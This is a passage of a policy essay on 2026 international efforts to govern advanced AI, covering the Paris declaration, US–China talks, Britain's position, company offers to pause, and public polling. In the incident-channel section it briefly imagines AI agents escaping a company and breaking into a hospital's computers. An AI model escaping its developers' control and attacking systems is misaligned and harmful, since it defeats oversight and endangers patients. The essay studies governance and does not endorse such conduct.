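The Paris declaration of 9 November goes further than the Call in that companies signed it too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the governments that had signed on the first day. The next day's version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI, but neither includes Google, Meta or the Chinese developers.

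The developers promised to install "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. The promise covers the period before release, which the Call's testing would miss. But the declaration doesn't specify what would oblige a company to use the mechanisms, so a company could install them and still train a superintelligence.

Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help expose secret projects. An engineer at OpenAI's headquarters would still have to rely on American law, because the United States didn't sign. The parties also agreed to share information about serious incidents and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

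The first version of the text mentions an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the second differs only in adding "verification". Supporters of a treaty should like the change, although the signatories didn't specify what they would verify, and this text, too, leaves out computing power.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. This seems right. The text contains no penalties, and the companies promised to follow standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a government with lax standards would ask very little of them.

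In November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious harm from the most capable models and asked even less of its signatories. Neither country signed the Call or the Paris declaration. More governments are now willing to ask for specific measures, but the United States and China, which matter most, have not joined them.

### What Washington and Beijing want

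The day after the Call appeared, Trump told the General Assembly that he would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and dismissed international efforts to control it as a "globalist scheme". According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice.

*Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Trump compared the warnings about AI with those about climate change. This is a bad sign for campaigners who hope scientists will persuade him, because he calls climate change a con job even though climate scientists have agreed about the basic problem for decades.

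The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives Washington a veto, which would address his first objection if he meant only UN bodies in which other countries could outvote the United States. But a veto wouldn't satisfy a government that doesn't want the pause at all.

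China has publicly been more supportive of international rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council for closer cooperation and for equal attention to development and security. China had warned at a 2023 Council debate that AI must not become a "runaway horse". In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Zhang reports that on 14 September 2026 Chinese authorities published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their classification of AI risks and recommends technical and regulatory measures.

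None of these is a proposal to stop AI at a particular level of ability. Giving equal attention to development and security implies that development continues. China also gives up little by supporting a world organisation as long as it can rely on the United States to refuse.

China does seem to have more to gain from a ban. In the earlier game with invented scores, a state with a 90 percent chance of winning an open race expected 2.6 points at a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, so it preferred the race to a ban. Its rival, with a 10 percent chance, would expect to do terribly:

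0.95 × (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10) − 5 = −12.6

The state that is behind should therefore want a ban that everyone obeys, which would score 0, more than the leading state does. This fits the tone of the two governments' speeches. Yet Beijing hasn't asked for a ban. Its leaders may think their chances are much better than 10 percent, or dislike the inspections a ban would bring. They may also share the view of many Chinese experts that the competition is gradual and has no single winner.

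### What Trump and Xi wrote down

Trump made a deal on AI with China three days after rejecting a globalist scheme. The deal followed Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council also announced the dialogue and the channel, but called the subject AI rather than SI.

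The "super intelligence" dialogue that the United States and China have agreed to hold covers AI in general. The American name comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants people to say "super intelligence" instead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) could easily give the impression that the two governments had agreed to discuss the technology that campaigners want to ban.

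The announcements did not specify what counts as an incident, who would answer calls, or how soon one government must warn the other. The White House gave more detail about coal, stating that China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons from the United States in 2027 and 2028.

An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack. A call from Washington could explain what had happened and how to block the agents. The channel would be just as useful if the two countries relied on threats of sabotage, because each would need to tell an accident from an attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

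Calls between governments only help if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Even companies that intend to build superintelligence and expect to control it can support that phrase.

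The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, points out that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that agreement. If Bessent is right, the new agreement is much broader but harder to hold either government to.

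Spoken promises can cause disputes later, even when they are sincere. In February 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, assured Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO would not expand eastwards if a united Germany stayed in the alliance. No treaty included this assurance, and Russian and Western officials have argued ever since about what Baker promised and whether it was binding.

### Is anybody holding back?

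There is no good sign that the United States and China are tacitly restraining their AI development. Trump says he will encourage AI, and both countries are still building data centres. American export controls hold China back, but China hasn't chosen them.

The talks look more like the start of a treaty, because Bessent's military promise and the incident channel resemble two of the early steps that Scher and colleagues propose. But in their proposal those steps are designed to lead to a compute cap, and neither government has announced that aim. The United States and China have a hotline but have not held comparable negotiations. The Soviet Union and the United States had negotiated about nuclear tests for years before they set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban less than two months later.

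For now, the dialogue is crisis management. It makes an accidental conflict less likely while both countries continue to build more powerful AI. It could become arms control if the two sides discussed a limit that each could check, perhaps starting with the largest training runs. It could also remain an annual exchange of views for years.

### Britain wants an agreement but not a ban

The British government has had to address a ban more directly than most, because Alex Sobel's bill raised the question in Parliament. The government said the bill was not the right approach. On 11 September, as Stan recounts, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to change his mind. They also asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement in 2027.

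Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency. His foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right", and proposed a single set of global safety standards.

Standards specify how a company may build something, which assumes that there is an acceptable way to build it. If Miotti is right that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, no company could meet an adequate standard for it, and such a standard would amount to a ban. If governments wrote weaker standards that companies could meet, they would be approving superintelligence.

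The G20 has an advantage over the groups that signed the autumn declarations because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, and Washington has just rejected new global rules. Burnham could probably get all the members to sign a text about sharing incident reports. Getting them to accept a limit on development would require the White House to change its mind.

The 70 signatories make up only about 5% of the members of both houses. Their support matters more as evidence that the idea has become respectable, since few politicians in any country would have publicly endorsed it three years earlier.

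### "We would stop if everyone else did"

Company leaders have gone further than the American government in asking for AI development to slow down. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei have both called for this. Xinhua reports that several American industry leaders want a coordinated slowdown because they fear that AI will start to improve itself and that people will lose control of it.

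Coordination matters because a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors. The safety policies that Brundage examined worked against coordination, since they let each company relax its safeguards if others did.

An offer to stop if everyone else stops is easy to make, because somebody will always refuse. OpenAI can point to Google, Google can point to China, and all of them can point to Kratsios. An executive may be sincere and still never have to act on the offer. Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. That closely resembles the condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, except that Altman's company would judge its own evidence.

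Companies could make their offer to pause more believable by publishing its terms, including which competitors would have to join and how much computing power each company could use during the pause. They could also invite someone to check compliance. A private agreement to hold back products might break American competition law, so they would probably need the government's permission, and asking for it publicly would show who was blocking the pause.

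*Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the president's speech with the executives' trip to New York to ask for oversight. Industries rarely request international rules while their own government refuses them. This helps campaigners, who can quote the people building the technology. But Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for testing and reporting, which a government could grant in full without delaying any training runs.

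### What voters want

Americans are more cautious than their president. When the Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* in 2025, it also published a national poll. Hardin reports that 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

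The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support this, because the 95 percent must include people who had no opinion and some who would be happy with a fast race under a few safety rules. The 64 percent figure is the relevant one, and it is already high. However, it comes from an organisation that campaigns for a prohibition, and Hardin's announcement gives neither the sample size nor the exact questions. Small changes in wording can change the answers a great deal when most people have never thought about a subject.

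A poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, has no such connection to the campaign. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that the share of adults who hold that view is also 64 percent, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 percent think AI is developing too slowly. But people who think it is developing too fast might want anything from better tests to a total ban. The result doesn't show how many would want American companies to stop if they doubted that China would stop too, or if a treaty meant losing some of the AI services they already use.

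Public support for a treaty has been a poor guide to whether the US Senate will ratify it. Polls in 1999 put support for a treaty banning all nuclear tests at around 80 percent. The Senate rejected it that October by 51 votes to 48, and ratification needed a two-thirds majority in favour. Most voters liked the treaty, but few would have changed their vote over it, so senators could safely oppose it. A president could avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement on AI, but the next president could abandon that more easily than a treaty.

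Public pressure can take years to affect policy. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and that November a freeze won in eight of the nine states that voted on it. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states two years later. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve, and Gorbachev certainly deserves a lot. Public support for slowing AI probably also makes it easier for a president to negotiate, but doesn't force one to.

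These polls also cover only Americans. Chinese leaders watch public opinion closely, but nobody can vote them out for building superintelligence.

### Who has endorsed a ban, or sabotage?

No government with a leading AI industry appears to have publicly endorsed an international ban on superintelligence. Support comes from legislators, scientists and a large part of the public. The governments that signed the Call and the Paris declaration have agreed to much less than a ban, and Britain has refused to support even a domestic one.

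No such government appears to have announced that it would sabotage a rival's project, either. Such a public doctrine would have a precedent. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, its prime minister, Menachem Begin, declared that Israel would not allow its enemies to develop weapons of mass destruction. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Neither the United States nor China has issued a similar warning about data centres.

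A government's public silence is weaker evidence about whether it would sabotage AI projects than about whether it would support a ban, because it can prepare a cyberattack in secret, while secret support for a treaty is of little use. American and Chinese intelligence agencies may well have made such preparations, but these deter only those who suspect them. If a large American data centre failed tomorrow, officials in Washington would have no Chinese statement to help them decide whether it was a warning about superintelligence, the first move in a war or an equipment failure.
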